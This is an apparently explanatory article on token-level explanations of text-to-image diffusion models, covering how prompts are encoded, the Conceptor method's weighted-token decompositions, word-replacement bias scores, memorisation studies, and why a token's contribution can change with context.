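# Token-level explanations of text-to-image diffusion models and their dependence on context

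## What is a token-level explanation of a text-to-image model?

A text-to-image model turns a written prompt into a picture. Stable Diffusion and FLUX, two widely studied families, are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image remains. A token-level explanation describes how much each token, a word or piece of a word in the prompt, contributes to what the model produces. Suppose the prompt "a respected doctor at the hospital" yields mostly pictures of men. A token-level explanation might attribute most of that to "doctor" and almost none to "the".

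People want such explanations because the words are the part of the system they can easily change. But the words pass through several stages of computation, most of which mix information from different words. So it helps to follow the doctor prompt through these stages before asking what it could mean to credit one word with part of a picture.

### From prompt to picture

A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, described CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match images with captions. CLIP's text network became the text encoder of Stable Diffusion, and its vocabulary has 49,152 tokens. Common words are usually single tokens, and so are some more unusual ones, such as "Fortnite", as Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2023) note in *The Hidden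 Language of Diffusion Models*. Other words are split into several tokens, as "cube" is into "cu" and "be". Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, estimate that the tokenizer of T5, a language model whose encoder several newer image models use, splits about 32% of the words in the captions of MSCOCO, a standard image dataset. Each token of a split word gets its own score, so these scores must be combined to give a score for the whole word.

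The encoder looks up an input embedding for each token, a vector (a list of numbers) that is the same each time the token occurs. It then adds a second vector that marks the token's position in the prompt. At this stage, the vector for "doctor" depends on its position but not on which other words are in the prompt.

That changes in the layers of the text encoder, which let each position take in information from others by self-attention. In the simplified notation of Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), who introduced T5 in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, the operation is

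y_i = Σ_j w_ij x_j

The new vector at position i is a weighted sum of the vectors at all positions j, with weights w_ij that the network computes from the vectors. The last layer outputs a contextual embedding for each position. CLIP applies a causal mask, which sets w_ij to zero whenever j comes after i. The contextual embedding of "doctor" can therefore contain information about "respected", which comes before it, but not about "hospital", which comes after it. The embedding of "hospital" can contain information about every token before it. T5's encoder has no causal mask, so tokens can influence each other in both directions. In both encoders, a token has the same input embedding in every prompt, but its contextual embedding can change with the prompt.

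Stable Diffusion also fits every prompt to 77 token positions, cutting off longer prompts and padding shorter ones. *STEDiff* (2026) describes a version that adds a start marker, an end marker, and then more end markers until all 77 positions are full. If each of the six words in the doctor prompt takes one token, about 70 positions hold end markers. *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that these positions still absorb information from the prompt, because CLIP does not mask its padding. *STEDiff* found that a single end marker's vector was enough to produce images similar to those produced with all of them. This is consistent with how Radford and colleagues trained CLIP, which uses the vector at the end marker as its summary of the whole text.

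The image begins as noise. In the design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) describe in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the noise fills a grid of numbers called the latent, which is smaller than the image's pixel grid. At each step, a denoising network takes the current latent and the contextual embeddings and estimates the noise still present, and the sampler removes part of it. After the last step, a decoder converts the latent into an image. The network is trained on captioned images to which the developers have added noise, and training penalises the squared difference between the noise they added and the noise it predicts.

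The seed is the number that fixes the starting noise. Different seeds give different pictures for the same prompt, so seeing what a word did requires keeping the same seed and changing only the text. Even then the comparison can be rough. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) report in *What the DAAM* that minor perturbations of the input gave significantly different images in pilot experiments.

Classifier-free guidance makes the image follow the text more closely. At each step, the network estimates the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and the sampler uses (1 + w) times the first estimate minus w times the second (Ho and Salimans, 2022, *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*). A larger w improves individual images but reduces variety. It also magnifies the difference the text makes, so the measured effect of a word depends partly on w.

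### How the text enters the image

In Stable Diffusion's earlier versions the denoising network is a U-Net, which shrinks the latent and enlarges it again, and which reads the text through cross-attention:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Q contains one query vector for each patch of the image. K and V contain one key vector and one value vector for each text position, and d is the length of a query or key. The model uses learned matrices to compute the queries from the latent, and the keys and values from the contextual embeddings. The product QKᵀ gives a score for every pair of patch and text position. Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a moderate range, and the softmax turns each patch's scores into positive weights that sum to one. Each patch then receives the weighted average of the value vectors. Because the weights sum to one, a token can gain weight at a patch only if other positions lose some.

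Every layer of the U-Net reads the same contextual embeddings at every step and never alters them. Newer models have largely abandoned this design. In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) built Stable Diffusion 3 around a diffusion transformer that joins the text and image vectors into one sequence and applies attention across all of it. Text and image keep separate learned weights, but both sets of vectors are updated. The text part of the sequence has 154 positions, 77 from CLIP and 77 from T5. FLUX works in a similar way, and Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025) describe in *ConceptAttention* how each such layer passes revised prompt vectors to the next. Deeper in the network, the vector at the position of "doctor" therefore also contains information about the partly generated image. Stable Diffusion 3 also receives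 a summary vector for the prompt, which has no token position.

*Padding Tone* (2025) shows that the padding's effect on the image depends heavily on the model's architecture. Its experiments replaced either the prompt's vectors or the padding's with vectors computed without the prompt. In Stable Diffusion 2 and XL, which use cross-attention and a text encoder that stayed frozen in training, the padding had practically no effect. This need not contradict *STEDiff*, because *Padding Tone* treats CLIP's end marker as a special case. In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, padding that started with no useful information gained some during denoising and affected the image.

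### Three kinds of explanation

One way to explain a concept is to learn a list of weighted tokens. Conceptor, a method by Chefer and colleagues, searches the vocabulary for a weighted sum of tokens that reproduces the model's images of the concept. For example, it decomposed a generated snake into "twisted" and "gecko".

An attention map shows which parts of the image are associated with a word. Tang and colleagues' method, DAAM, adds up the cross-attention weights that a word receives across the network and the denoising steps, and displays them as a heat map over the image. For the prompt "monkey with hat walking", it produces maps for "monkey" and "hat", and also for the verb "walking".

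The remaining kind of explanation is a score calculated by removing a word from the prompt. Lin, Monteiro Paes and colleagues (2023), in *Word-Level Explanations for Analyzing Bias in Text-to-Image Models*, ran the doctor prompt through Stable Diffusion 1.4. Deleting a word often leaves an ungrammatical prompt, so they used BERT, a language model, to fill the gap with other words. They then used CLIP to classify each image as male or female.

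| Word replaced | Share of images classed as female | Change |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.160 | |
| "a" | 0.133 | −0.027 |
| "respected" | 0.267 | +0.107 |
| "doctor" | 0.533 | +0.373 |
| "at" | 0.200 | +0.040 |
| "the" | 0.200 | +0.040 |
| "hospital" | 0.000 | −0.160 |

"Doctor" stands out with a score of 0.373, while the scores for "at" and "the" suggest that a change of about 0.04 means little. However, one of the substitutes for "doctor" was "nurse", which Lin and colleagues found to push images towards women, so part of the 0.373 may come from the replacements rather than from "doctor".

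The explanation can also depend on whether a word is removed before or after the prompt is encoded. If the word is deleted from the prompt, the encoder recomputes the contextual embeddings without it. *Follow the Flow* (2025) instead encodes the full prompt, keeps the contextual embeddings at chosen positions and replaces all the others with padding vectors. The kept embeddings still contain whatever the encoder mixed into them from the removed words.

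### The assumption of stable contributions

A weighted list invites the reader to go down it one element at a time: this much "gecko", this much "twisted". That is safe only if each token contributes roughly the same thing wherever it appears. To put it a little more exactly, let f(S) be some measurement of the images that a set of tokens S produces, such as the share showing women. The assumption is that for each token i there is a number c_i with

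f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ≈ c_i

whatever the other tokens in S are. The left-hand side is the token's in-context effect. When S is empty, what the token makes the model draw is its solo effect. Where a joint effect is not the sum of the separate ones, the remainder is an interaction, and a list with one number per token has no place to record it. Attention maps need a cousin of the same assumption, namely that the vector at the position of "doctor" still stands for "doctor".

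The pipeline doesn't guarantee any of this, and ambiguous words are an obvious problem. Radford and colleagues observed that CLIP's encoder, given only a class name, cannot distinguish a construction crane from the bird, or a boxer dog from an athlete. They also noted that single-word captions were relatively rare in CLIP's training data, so measuring a word's effect on its own tests the model under somewhat unusual conditions.

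Spingarn and colleagues ran a more direct test. They replaced each word's contextual embedding with its average over unrelated sentences in which the word stood at the same position. This removes information about the rest of the prompt but keeps word identity and order. With diffusion transformers, an automated judge rated the resulting images no worse than the normal ones in at least 65% of cases for most models and benchmarks. With the U-Nets of Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL, the figure on one benchmark was only 0.2% and 4%, respectively. The older models evidently depend on the context that the encoder mixes in. In the newer models, a word's contribution may still vary between prompts, because the same input vector can have different effects. Spingarn and colleagues suggest that the transformer itself computes the relations between words.

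### Uses, and the price of a wrong explanation

The most developed use of token-level explanations is finding bias. Lin and colleagues scored 150 prompts of the form "a confident doctor at the mall" and found that "nurse", "caring" and "salon" pushed images towards women, while "scientist" and "rational" pushed them towards men. Someone who trusts these scores can use them to choose which word to change. But for "the ceo of a fortune 500 company", which produced only images of men, every word scored zero on its own because the remaining words were enough to keep the images male. Someone looking only at those scores would conclude that no word was responsible. "Ceo" and "company" showed an effect only when Lin and colleagues also replaced words in pairs.

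Users can also diagnose failed prompts with token-level explanations. Tang and colleagues found that "a giraffe and a zebra" gives one animal or the other, not both. *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)* (2024) traces such mix-ups to the causal mask, which lets information about the cat flow into the vector for "dog" in the prompt "a cat and a dog". An explanation that treats this vector as representing only the dog would mislead the user about where the fault lies.

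Token-level explanations are also used to study memorisation, where a model relies on particular people or reproduces training images. Using Conceptor, Chefer and colleagues found that the model represents "a president" partly by blending features of Obama and Trump. For outright copies, *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2024) looks for "trigger tokens", so that a model's owner can advise users to rephrase or drop them. *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention* (2024) supports this idea with a test on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Masking the 60% of positions with the least attention hardly changed the memorised images, which changed quickly only once more than 90% were masked. The test could mask any position except the start marker, so it does not show on its own whether the decisive positions are words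 or end markers. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) gives a reason to keep the question open. CLIP's training concentrates on the end marker's vector, but Stable Diffusion attends to every position, including ones that the training never explicitly taught to carry meaning. If the end markers do cause the copying, deleting a trigger word works because it changes their vectors, and masking only the word's own vector might not prevent the copying.

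## How does Conceptor explain a concept as a weighted sum of tokens?

Suppose that some blend of other words makes a model draw the same pictures as "president". The words in that blend are then evidence of how the model represents presidents. This is the idea behind Conceptor, which Chefer and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024. They write the blend as

w* = Σ_i α_i w_i, with every α_i ≥ 0

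Here w_i is the input embedding of token i and α_i is its coefficient. The result, w*, is a vector of the same size as an input embedding, so it can take the place of a word in a prompt. This is why it is called a pseudo-token. The text encoder processes it as it would any word. The decomposition is the list of tokens with their coefficients, and each token in the list is an element.

Because no coefficient can be negative, each token can only add to the concept. This makes the list easy to read as a set of ingredients, but it cannot express a subtraction such as "like a king, but without the crown".

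### Learning the coefficients

Chefer and colleagues worked mainly with Stable Diffusion 2.1. For each concept, they generated 100 images from a prompt such as "a photo of a president", and the blend has to reproduce these images. They then narrowed the vocabulary to the 5,000 tokens that CLIP rates as most similar to the average of the images. This removes many punctuation marks and other meaningless entries and speeds up training. The example command in their published instructions also excludes the concept's own word, since otherwise "dog" could be explained as "dog". However, some lists in the paper contain part of the concept's name, such as "medieval" for "medieval village life".

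A small neural network with two layers then gives each remaining token its coefficient:

α = f(w) = σ(W₂ σ(W₁ w))

W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, and σ sets negative numbers to zero, so the coefficients are never negative. The weighted sum of all the candidate tokens, w*_N, goes into the prompt "a photo of a ...".

The rest of the procedure works like the diffusion model's own training, with the 100 images as training data and the pseudo-token in the prompt. The reconstruction loss is the usual squared error of the predicted noise. But this training updates only the small network that sets the coefficients and leaves the diffusion model unchanged.

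A sum over thousands of tokens would explain little, so Conceptor keeps only the 50 tokens with the largest coefficients, and w* is the sum of those. A second loss makes sure that not much is lost in the cut:

L_sparsity = 1 − cosine(w*, w*_N)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so the loss is zero when the weighted sum of the top 50 tokens points the same way as the full sum. The loss penalises the remaining tokens only to the extent that they change the sum's direction. Despite its name, it does not count tokens or penalise small coefficients. It has a weight of 0.001 in the total loss. Training runs for at most 500 steps, with six images per step. Chefer and colleagues check the results on 20 further images every 50 steps and keep the version whose images are closest to the concept's images by CLIP's measure.

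The code that Google Research (2023) released rescales the sum to the average length of the vocabulary's input embeddings before it enters the prompt, a step the equations leave out. Doubling all the coefficients therefore changes nothing, and a coefficient has meaning only relative to the others. Deleting one element also changes the scale of all the remaining ones. So α_i is not the stable contribution c_i of the previous section, even though the list looks like a table of such contributions.

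### Why a network sets the coefficients

Learning one weight per token directly would leave the weights underdetermined. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, an input embedding has 1,024 numbers, but 5,000 candidate tokens remain even after filtering, so many different lists of weights add up to the same w*. The image model receives only the sum, so its reconstruction error is the same for all of them.

Computing the coefficients from the embeddings limits which coefficients are possible, because the network has to learn a rule that maps a region of the embedding space to high coefficients. Tokens with similar embeddings therefore tend to get similar coefficients. Chefer and colleagues call this design choice critical, and they tested it by removing parts of the method one at a time on their set of 28 professions. The table gives two of their measures. CLIP similarity compares an image made with the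 decomposition to the image made from the concept's own prompt with the same seed, and 100 is a perfect match. FID compares two sets of images by the statistics of their features, and lower is better.

| Version | CLIP similarity | FID per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, 50 tokens | 87.0 | 108.0 |
| Coefficients learned directly | 78.0 | 142.9 |
| No sparsity loss | 80.3 | 146.4 |
| 10 tokens | 82.9 | 129.4 |
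| 100 tokens | 85.6 | 114.4 |
| The 50 tokens closest to the images by CLIP | 80.1 | 130.9 |

Learning the coefficients directly gave the lowest similarity in the table. A directly learned list can represent every solution that the network can, so the search must have gone wrong, either by fitting the training images too closely or by ending at a sum that depends on more than 50 tokens. The network evidently helps to find a good blend, but the resulting coefficients reflect both the image model and the kind of rule that the search tends to find. For example, a token may have a high coefficient partly because its neighbours in the embedding space should have one.

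The last row of the table shows that ranking words by CLIP similarity does not work as well as learning the list. Chefer and colleagues also refer to this row as the test of their 5,000-token filter, but it tests the filter only loosely. It replaces the learned list with a ranked one, so it doesn't show which words a search through all of the roughly 50,000 tokens would find.

### Tying a token to something visible

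The fifty weighted tokens for "snake" describe how the model depicts snakes in general. To find the ones that matter for a single image, Chefer and colleagues remove one token at a time from the sum, generate the image again from the same seed, and compare the new image with the old one using CLIP. If the similarity is above 95, they leave the token out, because removing it changed at most a small detail, such as a slight shift in pose. Otherwise they put it back. They repeat this process until a full pass through the list removes nothing.

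In Conceptor's examples, only two or three words remain. A snail is reduced to "ladybug" and "winding", sweet peppers to "fingers" and "pepper", and a lamp to "bulb" and "chandelier". Many of these links are visual and would be hard to guess from the words' meanings. The "cashmere" in a camel, for instance, supplies the texture and colour of its coat. Each list applies to a single image, and the list can differ between images of the same concept. One camel is "giraffe" and "cashmere", while another is "ostrich" and "cashmere".

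The deletion procedure limits what one can infer from such pairs. It removes tokens one at a time, so if two tokens can replace each other, only one will remain, and the order of deletion determines which. "Ostrich" might be in the final list only because "giraffe" was considered for deletion first. The code from Google Research starts with the smallest coefficients and deletes near-synonyms together, which reduces the problem for synonyms but not for pairs like "ostrich" and "giraffe".

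The test's other feature is that the released code compares images with the one the decomposition produces, not the one the word "snake" produces, so it finds the tokens on which the decomposition's image depends. These tokens explain the original snake only if the two images are close. On average, the two have a CLIP similarity of 86.2, well below the threshold at which the method treats two images as the same (95 in the paper, 0.93 in the code).

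The second way to connect a token to the image is to raise or lower its coefficient and see what changes. In the decomposition of "professor", the token "nerdy" controls the man's baldness, his glasses, his suit and the library behind him. In that of "sculpture", the token "abstract" makes a given sculpture more or less abstract. Because the other tokens keep their coefficients, this directly shows the token's effect in context. Chefer and colleagues add that this effect does not always match what the token does on its own, and that each element must be a single token, which excludes phrases such as "palm tree". Later methods have relaxed the single-token restriction. *Intrinsic Concept Extraction Based on Compositional Interpretability* (2026), for example, learns new tokens for the objects and attributes in an image, but it still combines them with positive weights.

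### How close the reconstructions come

The main evaluation covers 188 concepts: the 28 professions, ten everyday categories such as "frog" and "truck", ten emotions, ten actions, 100 entries drawn at random from ConceptNet (a database of common-sense knowledge), and 30 elaborate prompts such as "Medieval village life". For each concept, Chefer and colleagues generated images from 100 new seeds, once with the concept's own prompt and once with the decomposition.

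No earlier method did what Conceptor does, so "The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models" adapts several others for comparison. PEZ searches for a prompt made of existing tokens that reproduces a set of images. BLIP-2, a captioning model, provides two baselines. One is a single caption for the concept, and the other is a pseudo-token built from the words of many captions, weighted by frequency. The remaining three baselines are standard techniques for breaking a network's activations, here the U-Net's, into a small number of components.

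| Method | CLIP similarity | FID over all concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptor | 86.2 | 9.8 |
| PCA | 83.0 | 19.8 |
| k-means | 82.5 | 21.3 |
| NMF | 80.0 | 21.6 |
| PEZ | 79.1 | 18.2 |
| BLIP-2, one caption | 78.7 | 23.7 |
| BLIP-2, weighted words | 66.3 | 46.6 |

The FID of 9.8 is the most impressive result. Two batches of images from the concepts' own prompts have an FID of 7.1, so as a set, the decompositions' images are almost as close to the originals as a second batch of originals would be. Individual images match less closely. Conceptor's lead over PCA in CLIP similarity is about three points, much less than the variation between concepts, which has a standard deviation of 8.3. But PCA's components don't come with words attached, and Chefer and colleagues found most of them hard to interpret when they looked at how each one changed the images.

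PEZ is perhaps the most relevant comparison, because it also explains images with tokens. Its lists are often gibberish. For "rapper", it found "marin", "prodigy", "sturridge" and "noneeminem", while Conceptor found "Tupac", "Drake" and "hood". Conceptor's advantage in reconstruction is harder to interpret, because PEZ must build its prompt from whole tokens, while Conceptor can adjust 50 weights continuously. Some of the advantage may come from this freedom rather than from a better choice of words.

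Another experiment by Chefer and colleagues suggests that the model predicts noise better when its input is less restricted. They added fresh noise to 100 test images per concept and measured how well the model predicted it when given the concept's own word, the decomposition, or a vector optimised without restrictions. The unrestricted vector did best, but it is not made of words and does not explain the concept. The decomposition came second and the concept's own word last. In one example, denoising a picture of a nurse with the word "nurse" added hats and face masks that were not in the original, while the decomposition preserved the picture.

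Chefer and colleagues take this as a success, since the decomposition generalises to images outside its training set. But if the weighted sum w* reconstructs pictures of nurses better than "nurse" does, it must contain something that "nurse" lacks, and they write that it learns additional features to improve the denoising. A reader of the list of tokens cannot tell which ones belong to the word's representation and which are there because they help with the reconstruction.

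A user study tested whether people find the lists sensible. Participants saw six images of a concept and three descriptions of it, from Conceptor, PEZ and BLIP-2's single caption, and chose the one that best captured all the features in the images. Across eight concepts and 160 responses, they chose Conceptor's description 70% of the time, the caption 26.9% and PEZ's description 3.1%. Participants clearly preferred Conceptor, but they were judging how well the words fit the pictures. They could not judge whether the model used those words to make the pictures, so the study measures plausibility and not faithfulness.

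Conceptor can produce a convincing list of tokens even when their blend reproduces the object poorly. In a smaller experiment, Chefer and colleagues ran it on photographs of a particular dog, a toy sloth and an odd monster doll. The reconstruction got worse the further the object was from anything the model had learned, but the lists stayed reasonable. For the monster, which has fur and strange limbs, the list included "woolly", "Elmo", "crab" and "shrimp".

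### Does a second run give the same list?

Many lists of tokens can yield the same sum, so Conceptor might find a different list each time it runs. To test this, Chefer and colleagues repeated the procedure two more times for each concept, with new training images and a new starting point for the small network, and counted how many of the original top tokens reappeared. The table gives the average overlap between the original list and each repeat.

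| Tokens compared | Concrete concepts | Abstract concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 80.3% | 72.0% |
| Top 25 | 70.7% | 63.8% |
| Top 50 | 57.9% | 51.3% |

The count requires an exact match, so a synonym counts as a miss and the real agreement is probably higher. The top of the list is fairly stable, and the lower half is much less so. It is reasonable to take the first few elements seriously and to be wary of a claim that rests on the fortieth. But the test also keeps the method fixed, so if the network's bias toward certain kinds of lists introduces an error, the same error will appear in every run.

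Changing the method gives more mixed results. In one variant, Chefer and colleagues replaced the reconstruction loss with a loss based on CLIP similarity, and they conclude that the findings do not depend on the loss. This holds for "painter", where "Monet" and "Picasso" lead both lists. For "bird", the original list begins with "teal", "beak" and "brown", while the variant's begins with "kingfisher", "bunting" and "bluebird". Of the elements shown, the two lists share only "finch". Both are sensible descriptions of birds, but they would lead to different accounts of how the model represents a bird, the first based on colours and body parts and the second mostly on species.

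### Presidents, painters and cranes

In the best-known findings, the model seems to build some concepts out of famous examples, which Chefer and colleagues call exemplars. The elements of "president" include Obama, Trump, Biden, Nixon and Lincoln. Those of "composer" include Schubert, Beethoven, Chopin and Mozart, and those of "basketball player" include Kobe, LeBron and Shaq. In the image of a president mentioned earlier, which blended Obama and Trump, removing "Trump" left a man who resembled Obama. Chefer and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise by mixing several people as well as by copying a single training image. When they deleted the famous names from the decompositions, the reconstructions became much worse.

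The evidence for presidents is relatively strong because a different model gives a similar result. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses a different text encoder, trained on different data, and its list for "president" also consists mostly of names, including "barackobama", "nixon" and "roosevelt". But some tokens are ambiguous, and readers take them as people because the concept suggests it. "Washington" is also a city, "Jordan" is also a country, and the list for "rapper" includes "Weekend", presumably for the singer The Weeknd.

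Chefer and colleagues generated 100 images of painters and applied the single-image procedure to each. In 67 of them, at least one famous artist's name remained after the deletions. Removing the names either changed the painting on the easel entirely or removed it from the picture. No artist appears in the prompt, so the model seems to have a hidden reliance on particular styles, which would matter in disputes about what artists are owed for the use of their work in image models.

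On Stable Diffusion 1.4, however, the elements listed for "painter" are "painting", "watercolor", "sketch", "studio", "pastels" and similar words, with no artists among them. Artists' names may still appear further down, but the reliance on Monet and Picasso could be specific to one model version, or to one of several lists that would work equally well. The figure of 67 does not help decide this, because all 100 tests started from the same 50-token decomposition, in which the artists were already prominent.

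Chefer and colleagues also examined words with two meanings. For "crane", the model drew a machine, but "stork" was among the elements, and reducing its coefficient changed the machine's structure. They conclude that the model used both meanings at once, taking the appearance from the machine and the shape from the bird. Similarly, "dating" influenced a picture of a single object for "date". For "big apple", the two meanings appeared side by side, as an apple and New York City.

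These are individual pictures, chosen to illustrate the point. Neither "crane" nor "president" is among the 188 concepts in the main evaluation, so the averages there don't directly measure how well the decompositions of these two concepts work. The manipulation shows that "stork" affects the shape of the crane that the blend produces. Concluding that the bird also shapes the crane that the word "crane" produces requires assuming that the blend and the word work in the same way inside the model.

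### Biases in the lists

Chefer and colleagues also read the decompositions for social bias. Their examples include the following:

| Concept | Some of its elements |
|---|---|
| Nurse | "mother", "wife", "woman" |
| Journalist | "jews", "refugee" |
| Opera singer | "fat", "obese" |
| Professor | "men" |
| Drinking | "blonde", "millennials" |
| Secretary | "ladies", "girl", "hostess" |
| Pastor | "gospel", "Nigerian" |

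*The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models* tests some of these decompositions by lowering the coefficients of certain tokens and comparing the results with the original images for the same eight seeds. The tokens were terms for women in "secretary" and "nurse", "men" in "professor", and terms for body weight in "opera singer". The people in the images changed accordingly, while other features mostly stayed the same. This supports the claim that these tokens have the effects their names suggest. It also offers a way to produce less stereotyped images, provided the decomposition replaces the original word in the prompt.

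Chefer and colleagues present it as a strength of the method that it finds associations, such as the link between "journalist" and "jews", that are not necessarily visible in the images. This link might be a real association that subtly affects the pictures. The token "jews" might also have received its coefficient because its embedding lies near those of other words common in news reports, and might contribute little by itself. Testing this would require varying only that coefficient over many seeds and measuring what changes, as they did by eye for gender and weight.

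## Why can a token act differently inside a decomposition than alone?

Stable Diffusion draws Link, the video game hero, when given only the token "link". Inside the decomposition of "bridge", the same token adds a solid span between the two edges of the image. Chefer and colleagues found this by varying the token's coefficient and comparing the results with the image from the token alone. CLIP's tokenizer converts text to lower case, so the hero's name and the ordinary noun share one token and one input embedding. The difference must therefore come from the other elements in the sum.

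Their only other illustration is "coconut" in the decomposition of "palm tree", and they describe only the "link" case in words. They list the effect as a limitation of their method but don't estimate how common it is, and two chosen examples aren't enough to estimate that. The examples do show that a decomposition can't be read safely by imagining what each word would draw on its own.

### Two different measurements

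Let f(w) be a measurement of the image that results when the vector w takes the last place in "a photo of a ...", with a fixed seed. For the bridge, f could score how clearly a span crosses the picture. The solo effect of token i is then f(w_i), or f(w_i) − f(0) if one wants to compare it with an empty vector. Changing a coefficient measures something else. It starts from the whole sum w* and adds a little more of the token. For a small amount ε,

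f(w* + ε w_i) − f(w*) ≈ ε ∇f(w*) · w_i

The gradient ∇f(w*) is a list of slopes, one for each of the 1,024 numbers in the vector, and it depends on the point w*. A step east takes a walker uphill on one side of a mountain and downhill on the other. Similarly, adding "link" can have one effect near the vector for a bridge and another elsewhere.

The solo and in-context effects agree in every context only if f is affine, which means that

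f(w) = a + b · w

for a fixed number a and a fixed vector b. In that case the gradient is b everywhere, and each token contributes b · w_i per unit of its coefficient, whatever else is in the sum. The converse holds too. If every token had the same slope at every point, the gradient could not vary, because the vocabulary has far more vectors than the space has dimensions and they almost certainly span it. A function with a constant gradient is affine.

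A text encoder followed by a denoiser is not affine. The encoder repeatedly divides vectors by a measure of their size, so doubling an input does not double the output. Attention uses a softmax, and the denoising network runs many times, each time on the result of the previous step. The rescaling in Conceptor's released code adds a further complication. If u is the direction of w* and s is the fixed length, adding ε w_i moves the rescaled vector by approximately

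ε (s / |w*|) (w_i − (w_i · u) u)

The subtraction removes the part of w_i that points in the same direction as w*. What remains of "link" therefore depends on the other elements, even before the encoder runs.

One can also write down how much another element j alters the effect of i. If the coefficient of j rises by δ, and one ignores the rescaling, the in-context effect of i changes by about

ε δ w_iᵀ H w_j

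where H is the matrix of second derivatives of f at w*. This is the interaction between the two elements, and it is zero for an affine function.

Token-level explanations can still be useful for small changes around a single w*. All elements share the same gradient there, so the effects of slightly changing their coefficients approximately add up. The slopes ∇f(w*) · w_i would describe this local behaviour better than the coefficients do, but they would apply only to that decomposition, and in practice one would have to average them over many seeds.

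### Summed elements and neighbouring words

"Context" can mean the other elements added into the same vector, as in Conceptor, or the other words in the prompt. Words in a prompt have their own positions, and self-attention can weight each one differently. *Follow the Flow* studies how information moves between these positions. Other words can have a large effect. In *Token Merging for Training-Free Semantic Binding in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) encoded "a cat wearing sunglasses and a dog wearing a hat", then gave the image model only the contextual embedding of "dog". Using an object detector, they measured a 69.6% probability of sunglasses in the resulting images.

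The elements of a pseudo-token are added together and share a single position in the prompt. The encoder receives only their sum, so attention cannot give "link" more weight than another element. Because of CLIP's causal mask, the contextual embedding at that position depends only on this sum and the fixed words "a photo of a".

Evidence about neighbouring words does not automatically apply to elements summed into one word's vector, because a model can have either kind of context effect without the other. As a simplified example, suppose that a prompt has two positions and that a single number, x or y, represents the vector at each. If the model's output is f(x, y) = xy, the effect of each word depends on its neighbour. But with y held fixed, f is affine in x, so the effect of each element summed into x does not depend on the other elements. If instead f(x, y) = x² + y², the neighbours do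 not change each other's effects, but elements summed into x do, because (x₁ + x₂)² contains the extra term 2x₁x₂.

The most direct evidence on summed input embeddings comes from language models. In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied soft thinking, which feeds a model a weighted sum of the embeddings of several candidate next tokens instead of choosing one. They compared the model's prediction from the sum with its predictions from the individual tokens over nearly a million steps of mathematical reasoning. The prediction from the sum was usually almost identical to the prediction from the token with the largest weight, and often almost completely different from the prediction from the token with the second-largest weight.

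In many of those steps, the heaviest token may have had most of the weight. So Wu and colleagues also built sums of two tokens with different meanings, weighted 0.6 and 0.4, and tracked which continuations the model favoured at each layer. Traces of both tokens grew in the first two or three layers. After that, the heavier token's continuations dominated and the lighter token's faded. An affine response would have kept the lighter token's contribution at 40%.

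Kawamura, Kawaguchi and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models*, found a different departure from addition. Their models write text by filling in masked positions over several steps, and, like the encoder in Conceptor, had no training on mixed embeddings. Kawamura and colleagues compared the prediction from mixed embeddings with two ways of combining the predictions from the separate tokens:

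additive: p(y) = Σ_i a_i p_i(y)

multiplicative: p(y) ∝ Π_i p_i(y)^(a_i)

Here p_i(y) is the probability of outcome y given token i, and a_i is that token's weight. In all four models, the actual predictions were between 2.6 and 26 times closer to the multiplicative mixture than to the additive one, by a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. The test used 70 short prompts. Kawamura and colleagues made each mixed embedding by rotating the embedding of a masked position towards the average of the candidates while keeping its length constant, rather than by taking a plain sum. This construction may explain some of the departure from the additive mixture.

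A multiplicative response would explain "link" rather well. An additive mixture keeps any outcome that one token makes likely, but a multiplicative one suppresses outcomes that another token with substantial weight makes very unlikely. Suppose "link" alone usually yields the hero and occasionally a connecting structure. If the other elements of "bridge" almost rule out the hero, the structure remains. This is a conjecture, since neither of these studies involved images.

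*Schrödinger's Bat* (White and Cotterell, 2022) gives a reason to expect image models to behave differently from language models. A language model has to pick one word, but a diffusion model never has to choose between two meanings, so both can influence the picture. White and Cotterell averaged the CLIP encodings of pairs of prompts and gave the result to Stable Diffusion. Both objects appeared in 41.5% of the images, only one in 55.2%, and neither in 3.3%. The rate at which both appeared ranged from 22 of 30 images for "cat" and "tree" to 5 of 30 for "bear" and "hat". These are favourable cases, since White and Cotterell report only pairs for which they had seen both objects appear.

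Hu and colleagues obtained similar combinations with Stable Diffusion XL. They added the contextual embedding of "hat" to that of "dog", together with the end-marker vectors, and found that such sums could add an object to an image or remove one.

Both of these experiments formed the sum after the text encoder, while Conceptor forms it before. Its elements therefore pass through the encoder together, and that may be where "link" stops producing the hero. One could test this by encoding each element of "bridge" separately, adding the contextual embeddings with the same coefficients, and seeing whether the hero returns.

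Similar concepts also blend after the encoder. White and Cotterell got a hybrid animal from "cat" and "dog", and a single black-and-white cat from "a completely black cat" and "a completely white cat". They suggest that similar concepts share part of the representation space. This is a particular problem for Conceptor because many of its lists consist of closely related concepts, such as the dove, quail, sparrow and finch in "bird".

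### Several senses in one vector

In a milder interpretation of the "link" case, the token's input embedding may always contain both the hero and the connection, and the other elements only determine which one appears. The token would then contribute the same thing to every sum, and its name would be ambiguous but not misleading.

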